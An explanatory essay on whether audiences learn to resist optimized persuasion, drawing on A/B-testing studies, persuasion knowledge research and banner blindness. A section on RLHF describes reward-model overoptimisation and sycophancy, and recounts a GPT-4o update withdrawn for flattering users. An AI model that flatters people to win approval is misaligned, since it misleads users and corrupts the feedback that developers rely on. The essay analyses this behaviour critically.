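# Audience Adaptation and Persuasion Knowledge as a Limit on Optimized Messaging

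## The argument that audiences adapt

Audience adaptation is the change in how people respond to a persuasive message after they have encountered many others like it. For example, a traveller who sees "only 2 rooms left" on a hotel booking site for the first time has some reason to hurry. After years of seeing the notice beside nearly every hotel, the same traveller may ignore it. Much of what people now read on a screen is there because it drew a better response than the alternatives in a test. If audiences reliably adapt, there is a limit to what such testing can achieve.

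In Behavioral Scientist's *Consumers Are Becoming Wise to Your Nudge*, a researcher at the consultancy Trinity McQueen recalls interviewing a man named Chris about a client's website and its competitors. Chris scoffed at the count of rooms left, saying, "You see that everywhere." The consultancy's later survey suggested that many British adults share his reaction. It is unknown whether Chris ever believed such notices, but they can speed up sales. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 199 items that the retailer Bon-Ton sold online between August 2014 and January 2016. Bon-Ton posted a low-stock message when inventory fell below six, and the average time between purchases then fell from 4.85 days to 4.13, though only for slow-moving products.

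Bon-Ton's message was accurate. On Booking.com, the consumer group Which? (2019) clicked through from "only one room left on our site" and in some cases found more than 50 slightly different rooms for sale. Travellers there could learn that the prompt was sometimes misleading, although a good share of the group's members said it would still sway them.

### How testing picks the message

Optimized messaging uses messages chosen or altered through repeated testing to raise a measured response, such as clicks, purchases or approval. The optimizer is whatever searches for these messages, such as a marketer running tests, a ranking system or a training algorithm. On websites the usual tool is the A/B test. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes its simplest form. The system randomly assigns each user to the existing page (the control) or the same page with one change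 (the treatment), and records what both groups do. Holidays and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference in response must come from the change. The company keeps whichever version does better and tests the next idea against it.

Booking.com runs more than 25,000 such tests a year, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, who gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. That is long enough to see how people react to a message and often too short to see what they learn from it. Write $\tau$ for the effect of a change on a user's first day of exposure, and $\delta_t$ for whatever $t$ days of experience add or take away. A short test measures $\tau$ and the first few values of $\delta_t$. The company then lives with

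$$\tau + \lim_{t \to \infty} \delta_t .$$

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolated the second term by comparing two groups who saw the same new version of the search page on the same day. One group had seen it for weeks or months. The researchers drew the other group afresh each day from users who almost always got the old version, so any difference in clicking between the groups came from past experience. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The studies typically ran for about three months, and they led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

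Audiences sometimes learn enough to reverse a result. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. After one month these users were more active, with impressions up by about 0.4%, so a two-week test would have favoured removing the filters. After two years they were less active than everyone else. The biggest effects came from switching off the filters against clickbait and "adsfarm" content.

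The same experts think such reversals are rare. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Two months may be too short to settle the matter, given how long Facebook's reversal took to appear, and platforms run few longer tests. The known reversals cluster in content quality, in games that push players to spend, and in pricing. This pattern fits the argument that audiences adapt, since users have much more to see through in clickbait than in a tidier menu.

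### Four premises

A tactic here means a feature of a message used to increase the audience's response, whether or not it bears on the truth of the message or the quality of the offer. The argument that audience learning limits optimized messaging is as follows.

1. People come to recognize tactics they meet often.
2. Recognition lowers a tactic's effect.
3. The loss falls more on bad messages than on good ones.
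4. People learn at least as fast as the optimizer finds new tactics.

The conclusion is that optimized persuasion limits itself.

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) provides an academic basis for the first two premises. It proposes that people build up beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics and use these beliefs to cope with attempts at influence. The writer Cory Doctorow gives the boldest popular version of the argument in *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2018), where he lists persuaders that lost their influence: painted slogans for Pears soap, the Facebook game Farmville, and the headlines of the website Upworthy. "A large slice of any population will eventually adapt to any stimulus," he wrote in a companion piece, *With repetition, most of us will become inured* (2018). His list is weak evidence for such a general claim because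 it includes only things that faded.

Premises 1 and 2 support the modest conclusion that old tactics fade. That could be true even if people fall for persuasion as often as ever, each time for a newer tactic. A tactic can also fade for most people and still be profitable. Doctorow's own example is the slot machine. Nearly everyone tires of it, but the few who never do spend enough to keep the industry going. The average response to a tactic can therefore fall a long way while a system that optimizes for revenue keeps using it.

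The stronger conclusion that audiences end up judging well needs all four premises. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a traveller acts on 80% of true room notices and 80% of false ones, and a year later acts on 30% of each. The site's response rate has fallen sharply, but only because the traveller has become more distrustful in general. The traveller is no better at telling true notices from false ones and now misses more rooms that really were the last. If the figures had instead moved to 70% for true notices and 20% for false ones, the traveller would have gained discernment, which means accepting good messages more often than bad ones. If premise 3 fails and the others hold, optimized persuasion does limit itself, but only by making people less responsive to honest messages too.

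Google's data partly support premise 3. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and landing pages, drove their later willingness to click. Bad ads therefore reduce later clicks on search ads as a class. A user put off by a run of poor ads clicks less on the next one, whoever placed it and however useful it is.

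On premise 4, Doctorow concedes that persuaders will keep looking for new weaknesses, and Booking.com may have found one in its customers' scepticism. Irrational Labs' *4 Product Testing Results from Booking.com's Experimentation Machine* (2025), which draws on an interview with Kristina Gibson, a former director of product there, reports that total bookings rose when the company showed sold-out hotels alongside those with rooms. The consultancy's guess is that the sold-out hotels made "1 left" believable again. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the guess may be wrong. If it is right, Booking.com overcame a learned defence without needing to understand it, by testing changes and keeping what worked, but travellers' scepticism had also forced the site to back up its claim with real evidence.

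### Why a response rate falls

A response rate can fall for at least four reasons, each with different implications for the argument's premises, so a decline alone does not prove that people have seen through a tactic.

Chris read the notice, took it for a sales ploy and gave it less weight. This is discounting, the only one of the four that requires recognition in the sense of premises 1 and 2. In learned inattention, the person no longer looks at that kind of message because earlier ones were not worth reading. Better evidence can win back someone who discounts, but someone who has stopped looking will not see it. If Irrational Labs has read the sold-out result correctly, Booking.com's customers were mostly discounting. Learned inattention keeps people from seeing good messages as much as bad ones, so it does not support premise 3.

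People can also avoid the source by closing the account or booking elsewhere. The usual statistics, such as clicks per ad, are misleading here because they leave out people who have stopped visiting. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) breaks advertising revenue into visits, ads shown per visit, clicks per ad and price per click. Inattention and discounting reduce clicks per ad, while avoidance reduces visits. When LinkedIn showed some members more ads for three months, clicks per ad fell at once and then fell further. The later decline was much smaller than the first, but in most of the measures it had not levelled off when the three months ended.

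A company that tracks only clicks per active user can miss avoidance entirely, because users who leave drop out of the average. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that inserts ads between streams. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week and settled at 0.02 above the control, which looks harmless. But when the users who left were included, the expected remaining value of the audience had fallen by 0.70. The researchers built the departures into the simulation, so the figures show how an average can hide a loss, but not how often this happens.

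Responses can also fade simply because the novelty wears off. People try a new thing because it is new, then stop. They haven't recognized a persuasion tactic, and the next new thing will work just as well, so this cause doesn't support the argument that audiences adapt. Loss of novelty may explain most of Farmville's decline. But some declines that are labeled novelty effects have other causes. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's msn.com in which a button for the Mail app replaced the one for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the gain then shrank day by day. The researchers classed this as a novelty effect, yet they explain that people kept clicking because they expected the old button, until they learned that it had changed.

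Google's results help to separate the effect of novelty from users' learning about ad quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien found that users became less willing to click after seeing poor ads ("blindness") and more willing after seeing good ones ("sightedness"). A change losing its novelty could explain a fall in clicks, but not a rise above their starting level.

### The same argument about AI

Something close to A/B testing also shapes AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it out in three steps. First, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and an evaluator picks the better one, many times over. An evaluator is anyone who judges AI outputs, whether a paid rater or a user giving feedback. Next, developers train a second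 model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x, y)$, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big)}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it learned from the earlier model's answers. Training against it too hard leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

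The tactics here are features that win approval for an answer without improving it. The best known is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts do not warrant it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the work of Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. A reward model can learn this bias, and training can then amplify it, the process named in the title of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

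The hopeful reply has the same four premises as the hotel argument, with evaluators as the audience and the training algorithm as the optimizer. Evaluators read many answers, so they would come to notice the flattery and rate it lower, which would teach the next model to drop it.

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows the appeal of this reply and a difficulty with it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated its GPT-4o model using, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. Within three days it was clear that the model flattered people too much, and the company withdrew the update. Wide use exposed the flattery quickly, but it was staff who removed it, and users' ratings had probably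 helped to produce it.

Timing is a further difficulty that does not arise on the hotel site. Booking.com tests its notices on travellers who remember earlier ones. During training, a reward model keeps reflecting the preferences its evaluators had when they gave their judgments, so the optimizer can repeat the same flattery without lowering its score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only preferences gathered beforehand, from online RLHF, which can gather more along the way. In the offline form, evaluators could become expert at spotting flattery without affecting the model in training. Their learning matters only when developers collect new judgments from them and retrain the reward model, as in the repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues study. For AI, premise 4 therefore requires both that evaluators learn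 quickly and that their learning reaches the reward model before the optimizer has moved on.

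## The persuasion knowledge model

Research on shopping and advertising provides most of the evidence for the first two premises, that people come to recognize tactics and that recognizing a tactic weakens it. Earlier theories of persuasion concentrated on how the features of a message change people's attitudes. Friestad and Wright objected that these theories left out what people know about persuasion, and built their model around that knowledge. Thirty years of experiments have shown that people use this knowledge, but often only when something brings it to mind, and that using it does not always make them harder to persuade.

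### Target and agent

In the persuasion knowledge model, an agent tries to influence a target. Kirmani and Campbell (2009), in a chapter of *Social Psychology of Consumer Behavior*, describe how the agent combines knowledge of the topic, the target and how persuasion works in a persuasion attempt. The target responds using topic knowledge, agent knowledge and persuasion knowledge.

For a customer in a camera shop, topic knowledge includes the belief that last year's model is outdated. Her agent knowledge might be a stereotype that salespeople are pushy, or the fact that this salesman takes good photographs. Her persuasion knowledge includes the belief that shops bring out an expensive camera first so that the next one looks cheap, along with her views on how well this works, whether it is fair and what to do about it. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, she will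 rely more on what she knows about selling if she knows little about cameras.

Any of these beliefs can be false. A customer who mistakes a sincere compliment for a sales ploy is using persuasion knowledge just as much as one who spots a real ploy. Researchers who use the model study how such beliefs affect people's responses, without settling whether the beliefs are correct. Premise 3 requires that people judge messages well, and evidence that they use persuasion knowledge doesn't show that they do.

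Friestad and Wright call the target's response coping. The term covers more than self-defence, because targets have their own goals and can sometimes best reach them by accepting what the agent proposes. Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 strategies that consumers use with salespeople. Some guard against unwanted influence. A car buyer might study prices before visiting the dealership, or bring a friend who negotiates better. In others, the customer gets the salesperson to help. Someone buying a computer might ask a few technical questions to check that the salesperson knows the subject, state a price range to avoid hearing about unsuitable models, and then take the advice.

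A person who copes well in this sense shows discernment. The model allows for discernment but does not predict it, and it gives no reason to expect a more knowledgeable audience to simply respond less.

### How a feature becomes a tactic

The most important step for audience adaptation is what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. Suppose a salesperson mentions that he comes from the customer's home town, and she takes it as a pleasant coincidence. Over the next few months, several other salespeople also find something in common with her, and she concludes that stressing similarity is a sales tactic. When the next salesperson mentions sharing her home town, she hears it as part of a pitch, even if the words are the same and the remark is true.

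People can also recognize persuasion during an encounter or after it. One student told Kirmani and Campbell about being invited in eighth grade to an older sister's party while their parents were away. The sister offered a cigarette and a beer, which felt like an honour. Afterwards she explained that the student, having joined in, could no longer tell their parents. People expect persuasion much less from a sister than from a salesperson. Kirmani and Campbell suspect that recognizing it late causes more resentment than recognizing it early, because the target had stopped being careful.

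Repetition can also change a message's meaning. Kirmani's experiments in the 1980s and 1990s found that people take heavy spending on advertising as a sign of a good product, because they infer that the company believes in it. Beyond a certain point, they instead suspect that something is wrong with a product that needs so much promotion.

Children tend to take what people do at face value and begin to consider underlying motives at around age 11. But *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) cites several studies in which even young children had some elementary knowledge of marketers' tactics. That knowledge grows with age and exposure, and adults keep learning as marketers introduce new tactics.

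People can learn about a tactic without falling for it, by watching what happens to others or absorbing folk wisdom. In a widely used questionnaire on persuasion knowledge, respondents report whether they know when an offer is "too good to be true", a warning most of them probably heard before they needed it. Teaching can also work. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block found that an article describing an action as a persuasion tactic could lead readers to see it as one.

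But people may learn that a tactic works on others and still see no need to guard against it themselves. Sagarin and colleagues found that people tend to think they are harder to persuade than their peers. Kirmani and Campbell conclude that this illusion of invulnerability makes people easier to persuade, and that dispelling it would probably help them resist.

Their chapter leaves open how far such learning extends. A customer who has learned to distrust salespeople who claim to be like them may or may not notice when an advertisement does the same thing. That depends on carry-over, the share of what people learn about one tactic that also protects them against the next. If carry-over is low, a marketer can get around a learned defence by moving the tactic to a new setting.

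### Suspicion takes effort

People who know about a persuasion tactic do not always think of it when it is being used on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, ran several experiments to find out when people do. They predicted that it would depend on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the person has to spare.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes a study in which a salesperson flatters a customer. The motive is easy to see if the compliment comes before the purchase, but afterwards the salesperson seems to have little left to gain. Campbell and Kirmani compared the judgments of targets, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, with those of observers, who had nothing else to attend to.

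| | Flattery before the purchase | Flattery after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Busy target | Suspects a motive | Suspects less and finds the salesperson more sincere |
| Observer with attention to spare | Suspects a motive | Suspects a motive |

The explanation is that people judge others in stages. They first form an impression automatically, so a person who gives compliments seems nice. They may then correct that impression by considering what the person stands to gain, which takes effort. A customer has to keep up the conversation and think about the purchase, so she often stops at the first impression. An observer has attention left to make the correction. When the motive is obvious, the correction takes so little effort that even a busy customer makes it.

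Further experiments fit this account. When the researchers first brought persuasion motives to mind in a context unrelated to selling, busy targets became more suspicious. When they primed other ideas instead, even observers could fail to suspect anything. General reminders of persuasion tactics did not have the same effect as reminders of motives. To become suspicious of a compliment, a person may need to think about why it was given, not just remember that salespeople give compliments.

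These results suggest some caution about what people say in interviews. Chris was answering a researcher's questions about a website when he scoffed at the count of hotel rooms left, which put him in the position of the observer. A traveller comparing prices across several tabs late at night is much closer to the busy target and may not give the same notice any thought.

Using persuasion knowledge does not always take effort. Fransen and colleagues cite research by Laran and colleagues in which people used it automatically and without being aware of it. Perhaps suspicion takes effort at first but becomes a habit with enough practice, as reading does. That would strengthen the adaptation argument considerably, since optimized messages mostly reach people who are busy with something else.

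Motivation also affects whether people use their persuasion knowledge. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, found that people focused on avoiding losses were more alert to manipulation than people focused on making gains. When the researchers primed the gain-focused people to suspect manipulation, the two groups reacted similarly, so the gain-focused people evidently had the knowledge but had not been using it.

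Busy people can also be too suspicious. In Main's thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, consumers who considered flattery before a purchase corrected accurately for the salesperson's motive. Those who considered it after a purchase overcorrected and reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. This result is in tension with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that late flattery disarms busy customers. It also shows how persuasion knowledge can lead people to penalize a harmless message.

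Even when people correct their first impression, some of it may survive. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied how people respond to clearly insincere flattery (HKUST, 2010). People discounted the compliments in their explicit attitudes, which are under conscious control, but their implicit attitudes remained more favourable to the flatterer. If clicks and quick purchases depend more on implicit attitudes, a company that tests its messages by these measures could keep choosing flattery that its customers openly dismiss.

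### What a label changes

Sponsored content offers a direct way to study recognition. It is advertising presented as something else, such as a blogger's praise for a product the manufacturer supplied. Researchers show some people the content alone and others the same content with a disclosure, such as "#spon" or a line stating that a programme contains product placement. Any difference between the groups comes from the disclosure.

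*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 effects from 61 papers, which drew on 57 distinct data sets. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means the disclosure made no difference and a negative number means it lowered the response.

| Response | Average correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Understanding that the content is meant to persuade | 0.257 |
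| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical thinking | 0.110 |
| Attitude to the message | −0.060 (not statistically significant) |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.132 |
| Intention to buy or to act in the brand's favour | −0.023 (not statistically significant) |

Disclosure clearly helps people recognize advertising. It also slightly lowers their opinion of the brand, with a correlation of −0.108 that accounts for about 1% of the variation in attitudes. The effect on what they intend to do is close to zero. Marketers usually optimize for behaviour, so a tactic that people recognize could lower their opinion of the brand and still win the marketers' tests.

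The averages probably understate the effect of recognition on people who would otherwise have missed the advertising, because they also include people who overlook the label and people who would have recognized the advertisement without it. In studies where everyone had noticed the disclosure, its correlation with recognizing the advertising was 0.396, compared with 0.209 in the other studies.

Eisend and colleagues also fitted a model of the steps between seeing a disclosure and disliking a brand. In this model, a disclosure improves understanding of persuasive intent by two routes. One is direct, with a strength of 0.182. The other runs through recognizing the content as advertising: disclosure increases recognition (0.255), and recognition increases understanding (0.294). Multiplying along the second route and adding the first gives the whole effect:

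$$0.182 + (0.255 \times 0.294) \approx 0.257$$

Understanding the intent had a total effect of −0.326 on attitude to the brand. Recognizing the content as advertising had a total effect of −0.023, which was not statistically significant. Recognition leads to understanding, which lowers people's opinion of the brand. But recognition also makes the brand easier to recall, and people thought somewhat better of brands they recalled. In the fitted model, these effects and some smaller ones almost cancel out.

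This matches Campbell and Kirmani's finding that reminders of motives, but not of tactics, arouse suspicion. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if recognition includes some thought about what the persuader wants. Merely noticing that something is an advertisement may not harm the advertiser. One weakness in the evidence is that some of the studies measured understanding by asking about suspicion of ulterior motives, and people who already dislike a brand may be more likely to suspect such motives. Correlations cannot prove the model's assumption that understanding leads to dislike.

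The timing and wording of the disclosure made a large difference. Disclosure after the content had a correlation of −0.348 with attitude to the brand, compared with −0.048 for disclosure at other times. For credibility, the correlations were −0.423 and −0.014. People who learn late that they have been reading an advertisement may feel deceived, as Kirmani and Campbell's speculation about late recognition would suggest. Disclosures that stated the persuasive intent had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.203 for those that did not.

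The effect of disclosure differed by age in a way that fits the model. Disclosure had a correlation of 0.300 with recognizing the advertising among adults but only 0.019 among children and adolescents, so the labels barely helped the younger group recognize it. Their attitude to the brand became slightly more favorable with disclosure, although few of the studies tested people that young.

Another result bears more directly on adaptation, and it does not support the argument. Disclosures lowered attitudes to the brand less in later studies than in earlier ones, while their effect on persuasion knowledge held steady. People apparently still recognised the content as advertising but minded it less. The trend comes from comparing different studies, so changes in the brands, the labels or the participants could have produced it. But if familiarity did cause it, audiences adapted in a way that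 helped the persuader, perhaps because once everyone knows that bloggers take money from brands, people no longer hold it against any particular blogger.

### Tactics that people trust

Disclosure is only one way to activate persuasion knowledge. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of the wider research, reports that in most results people who used such knowledge coped more actively with persuasion and judged marketers' actions less favourably. The findings vary considerably, perhaps partly because people approve of some tactics.

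Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes research by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson, who asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics. Consumers rated promises to match a competitor's price or give a full refund as the most trustworthy. They rated comparisons with unrelated things, such as precious jewels, and claims that an offer was for a "limited time" only as among the least trustworthy.

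Isaac and Grayson then showed people an advertisement for headphones. Beforehand, they asked one group to consider why a company might use a particular advertising approach, and a control group to consider what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted good reviews from industry experts, the first group liked it more than the control group did. When it used testimonials from paid actors, the first group did not like it more than the control group did.

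This is the most encouraging evidence for premise 3 among these experiments, because using persuasion knowledge helped only the more credible message. Ahluwalia and Burnkrant found something similar in their research on rhetorical questions, which Kirmani and Campbell summarize. When the questions stood out, people who knew a lot about persuasion tactics thought about the persuader's reasons for asking. They were more persuaded if they already liked the persuader and less persuaded if they did not. People who knew little about tactics made no such distinction.

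Still, audiences may trust a tactic that is used dishonestly, or like a persuader who doesn't deserve it. A company can quote the three experts who liked its headphones and leave out the ten who did not. If audiences reward expert reviews, an optimizer will find more of them to quote, regardless of the headphones' quality. Grayson suggests that people trust price matching partly because they can check it. Being able to check protects them better than a favourable impression of the tactic, since a customer who tries to use a false price-matching promise will discover that it is false.

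The work on trusted tactics also casts some doubt on earlier experiments. Isaac and Grayson (2020), in *Priming Skepticism*, argue that researchers often activate persuasion knowledge with prompts that mention only bad motives. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones that mentioned both good and bad motives. The choice of prompt could change how sceptical people became. Some of the resistance that researchers have attributed to persuasion knowledge may therefore be a response to one-sided prompts, which marketers have no reason to use outside the laboratory.

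### Effects without a history

The model has generated experiments more successfully than it has explained their results. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) credit the field with demonstrating effects that apply to traditional advertising, and call for more theory to explain them. They see promise in dual-processing theories, which distinguish quick, automatic judgment from slower deliberation. Such a theory could explain both why a busy customer doesn't come to suspect a salesperson and why a flattered customer still likes the salesperson after her suspicion fades.

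Isaac and Calder also want research to move beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, where companies place their messages inside entertainment or information. In their working paper *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* (2023), they argue that the model must include what people know about marketing in the media and which cues in a situation activate that knowledge. This is a substantial change because the original model applies only when targets recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems explain in *The Washing Knowledge Model*. Isaac and Calder think that people may also respond to a persuasion attempt through implicit associations or broad beliefs about the media, without consciously recognizing it. If so, audiences could adapt in ways that researchers would miss by asking whether people recognized the attempt.

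Researchers also lack a standard way to measure persuasion knowledge, according to a review by Ham and colleagues that Nielsen and colleagues cite. Some measure a person's general understanding of tactics, built up over a lifetime. Others measure whether a particular message has made the person suspicious. This difference matters for the adaptation argument because premise 1 concerns the growth of lasting knowledge, while many experiments measure suspicion at the moment of exposure.

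Ham and colleagues also criticize the field for studying the target's knowledge and largely neglecting the agent's. In the model, both sides have persuasion knowledge, so it allows the agent to learn too. Premise 4 is about which side learns faster, and research on targets alone cannot settle that. This comparison is harder still when optimizers work by trial and error, as Booking.com's tests do, because they need no beliefs about persuasion.

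The larger gap is in evidence about change over time. The experiments on flattery, disclosure and headphone advertisements compare people who have a reason for suspicion with people who lack one, so they can show the effects of suspicion but not how many encounters it takes to develop or how long it lasts. Kirmani and Campbell asked 36 business students to write diary entries at least three times a week for six weeks, describing other people's attempts to persuade them. The diaries show the variety of persuasion in ordinary life, including attempts by parents, friends and managers as well as salespeople, but they do not track how anyone's response to one repeated tactic changed.

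Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, come closer to measuring the effect of long exposure by relating persuasion knowledge to advertising spending. Their meta-analysis covers 140 papers and 162 data sets. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending, as expected if people learn from the advertising around them, but began to fall beyond a certain level. The analysis compares separate studies, and those with more advertising in the background may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is causal, people learn about persuasion from exposure only up to a point, perhaps because those surrounded by advertising stop looking at it closely enough to learn from it.

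## Banner blindness and learned inattention to advertisements

A traveller who has learned to ignore notices like "only 2 rooms left" never judges them at all. Ignoring a message takes less attention than reading it or being suspicious of it, and Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers could not spare the attention that suspicion required. People ignore messages most when they have a task to finish. Learned inattention is also less selective than suspicion, because people learn to ignore a whole kind of message or a part of the screen.

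### What searchers miss

Benway and Lane reported in 1998 that people searching a web page often overlook its most conspicuous links. Benway named the effect banner blindness and describes a series of experiments on it in the thesis *Banner blindness*. Participants looked for specific items on pages where a banner stood apart from the ordinary links. They were unlikely to find an item if it was in the banner, and animating the banner did not help them find it. They missed banners more often at the top of the page, far from the other links, than lower down and closer to those links.

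Participants also missed plain-text banners, large and small, that did not look like advertisements. Yet when Benway gave one item in a list of search results a brightly coloured background, people chose it more often and more quickly. Bright colour seems to work only where people are already looking. Participants may have learned from earlier advertisements that a box at the top of a page is worthless, or they may have gone where the links were densest. The experiments cannot show where these habits came from, because participants had already formed them before taking part.

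Studies of text advertisements, the short notices with a link that search engines sell, give better evidence of learning. For *Text Advertising Blindness*, researchers built a 29-page travel site about Hawaii and asked 25 people to find facts on it. Half of the facts were in the main text and half in advertisements at the top or on the right. People took longer and failed more often when the fact was in an advertisement, and they missed more on the right than at the top. Position also mattered in an earlier experiment by Shrestha, Owens and Chaparro, in which 79.1% of participants found targets in the advertisements above a page's search results and 40.9% found those on the right. In a study by Cooke, people thinking aloud said they skipped the right-hand side because they had evidently learned to expect irrelevant things there, such as advertising.

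In *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, researchers swapped the two sides of a website, putting the advertisements on the left and the navigation menu on the right. People still overlooked the advertisements. They adapted to the new layout quickly, although they felt the tasks required more effort and succeeded less often. The learned inattention therefore seems to carry over strongly from one position to another, at least while the advertisements remain recognizable as a block. Advertisements disguised as ordinary content may be harder to avoid.

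Eye tracking can also test premise 3, that bad messages lose more than good ones, because researchers can vary whether an advertisement is relevant to a search. Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell did this on a page of search results. People gave more attention to the advertisements above the results when these matched the search. On the right of the page, where people had come to dismiss the advertisements, relevant ones got no more attention than irrelevant ones.

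### What people take in anyway

"Blindness" overstates the effect. Bayles (2000), in *Just How 'Blind' Are We to Advertising Banners on the Web?*, had 35 students search two web pages, one with an eBay banner and the other with an Amazon banner. Almost half later recalled seeing something where the banner had been. When the students were shown banners from six companies, 74% recognized both companies they had seen. Even among those who had recalled nothing, 79% recognized both. But eBay and Amazon were easy guesses for anyone asked which companies advertise online, and Bayles had no comparison group that had not seen the pages.

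In *High-Cost Banner Blindness*, Burke, Hornof and colleagues used about 100 different banners and tracked people's eyes as they searched for news headlines. People rarely looked directly at the banners and remembered few of them afterwards. They remembered animated banners even less well than still ones. The banners still slowed their search compared with plain grey rectangles, which suggests that avoiding looking at an advertisement takes some effort. In a simpler search for single words, the banners caused no significant slowing overall.

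Advertisements may also reduce how much people learn from a page, even when people successfully ignore them. In *Investigating the influence of ads on user search performance, behaviour, and experience*, 37 people searched a news collection with and without advertisements. They found about as many relevant documents either way, but they took longer with the advertisements and learned up to 38% more without them, as measured by a test afterwards.

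How much people ignore also depends on what they are doing. Burke and colleagues cite an experiment by Pagendarm and Schaumburg in which people browsing a site out of interest remembered the products in 3 to 17 times as many banners as people searching it for answers. Even the people who were browsing remembered details from only one or two of the 16 banners.

The pattern changes again on smartphones. *Perception and effectiveness of search advertising on smartphones* reports a small eye-tracking study of 20 people that found no blindness to search advertisements, although users still tended to avoid them. This may be because a phone screen has no separate margin that users can learn to ignore. If people look at an advertisement before scrolling past it, their behavior is closer to discounting than to learned inattention, and a better advertisement might persuade them.

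### Separating learning from the change itself

The laboratory studies test people who have already learned what to ignore. Observing the learning itself requires following the same people for months, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang did on a large scale in Google's study of search advertisements.

Running an A/B test for longer does not isolate this learning. Suppose a new version of the search page shows more advertisements, and its lead in clicks shrinks between October and January. Users may have become tired of the advertisements, or the extra ones may have been more useful before Christmas than after it. Google also keeps changing the rest of its system, and some of those changes affect the new page more than the old. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the effect of user learning was often much smaller than the effects of seasons and system changes. They tried to correct for these with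 statistical models, but gave up and instead compared groups that were seeing the same page at the same time and differed only in what they had been shown before.

They identified users by cookies, the small files through which a site recognizes a returning browser. Their two designs use three groups.

| Group | Before | During the study | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed | Old page | New page every day | Old page |
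| Control | Old page | Old page | Old page |
| Cookie-day | Old page | New page for a single day, with different users each day | Not needed |

The post-period design compares the long-exposed group with the control group after the study, when both see the old page again. Any remaining difference in clicking must therefore come from the months before. The same comparison before the study checks that the groups started out alike. However, the researchers learn nothing until the treatment has ended.

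The cookie-day design, which compares the long-exposed group with users getting the new page just for that day, gives results along the way. Let $\tau_t$ be the immediate effect of the new page on day $t$, including whatever the season does to it, and let $\delta_t$ be the effect of what the long-exposed users have learned by then. The long-exposed group differs from the control group by $\tau_t + \delta_t$ and the cookie-day group by $\tau_t$, so subtracting one from the other leaves the learning:

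$$(\tau_t + \delta_t) - \tau_t = \delta_t$$

Cookies identify people imperfectly. Someone who clears them looks like a new user, and people who keep them for three months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect such errors to vary with the quality of the advertisements, whereas their results did. They also ran checks in which no effect should have appeared, and found that larger changes to the page produced larger effects.

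### Blindness and sightedness

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, give the exponential curve that Google's researchers fitted to the change in click rate:

$$U(t) = \alpha\,(1 - e^{-\beta t})$$

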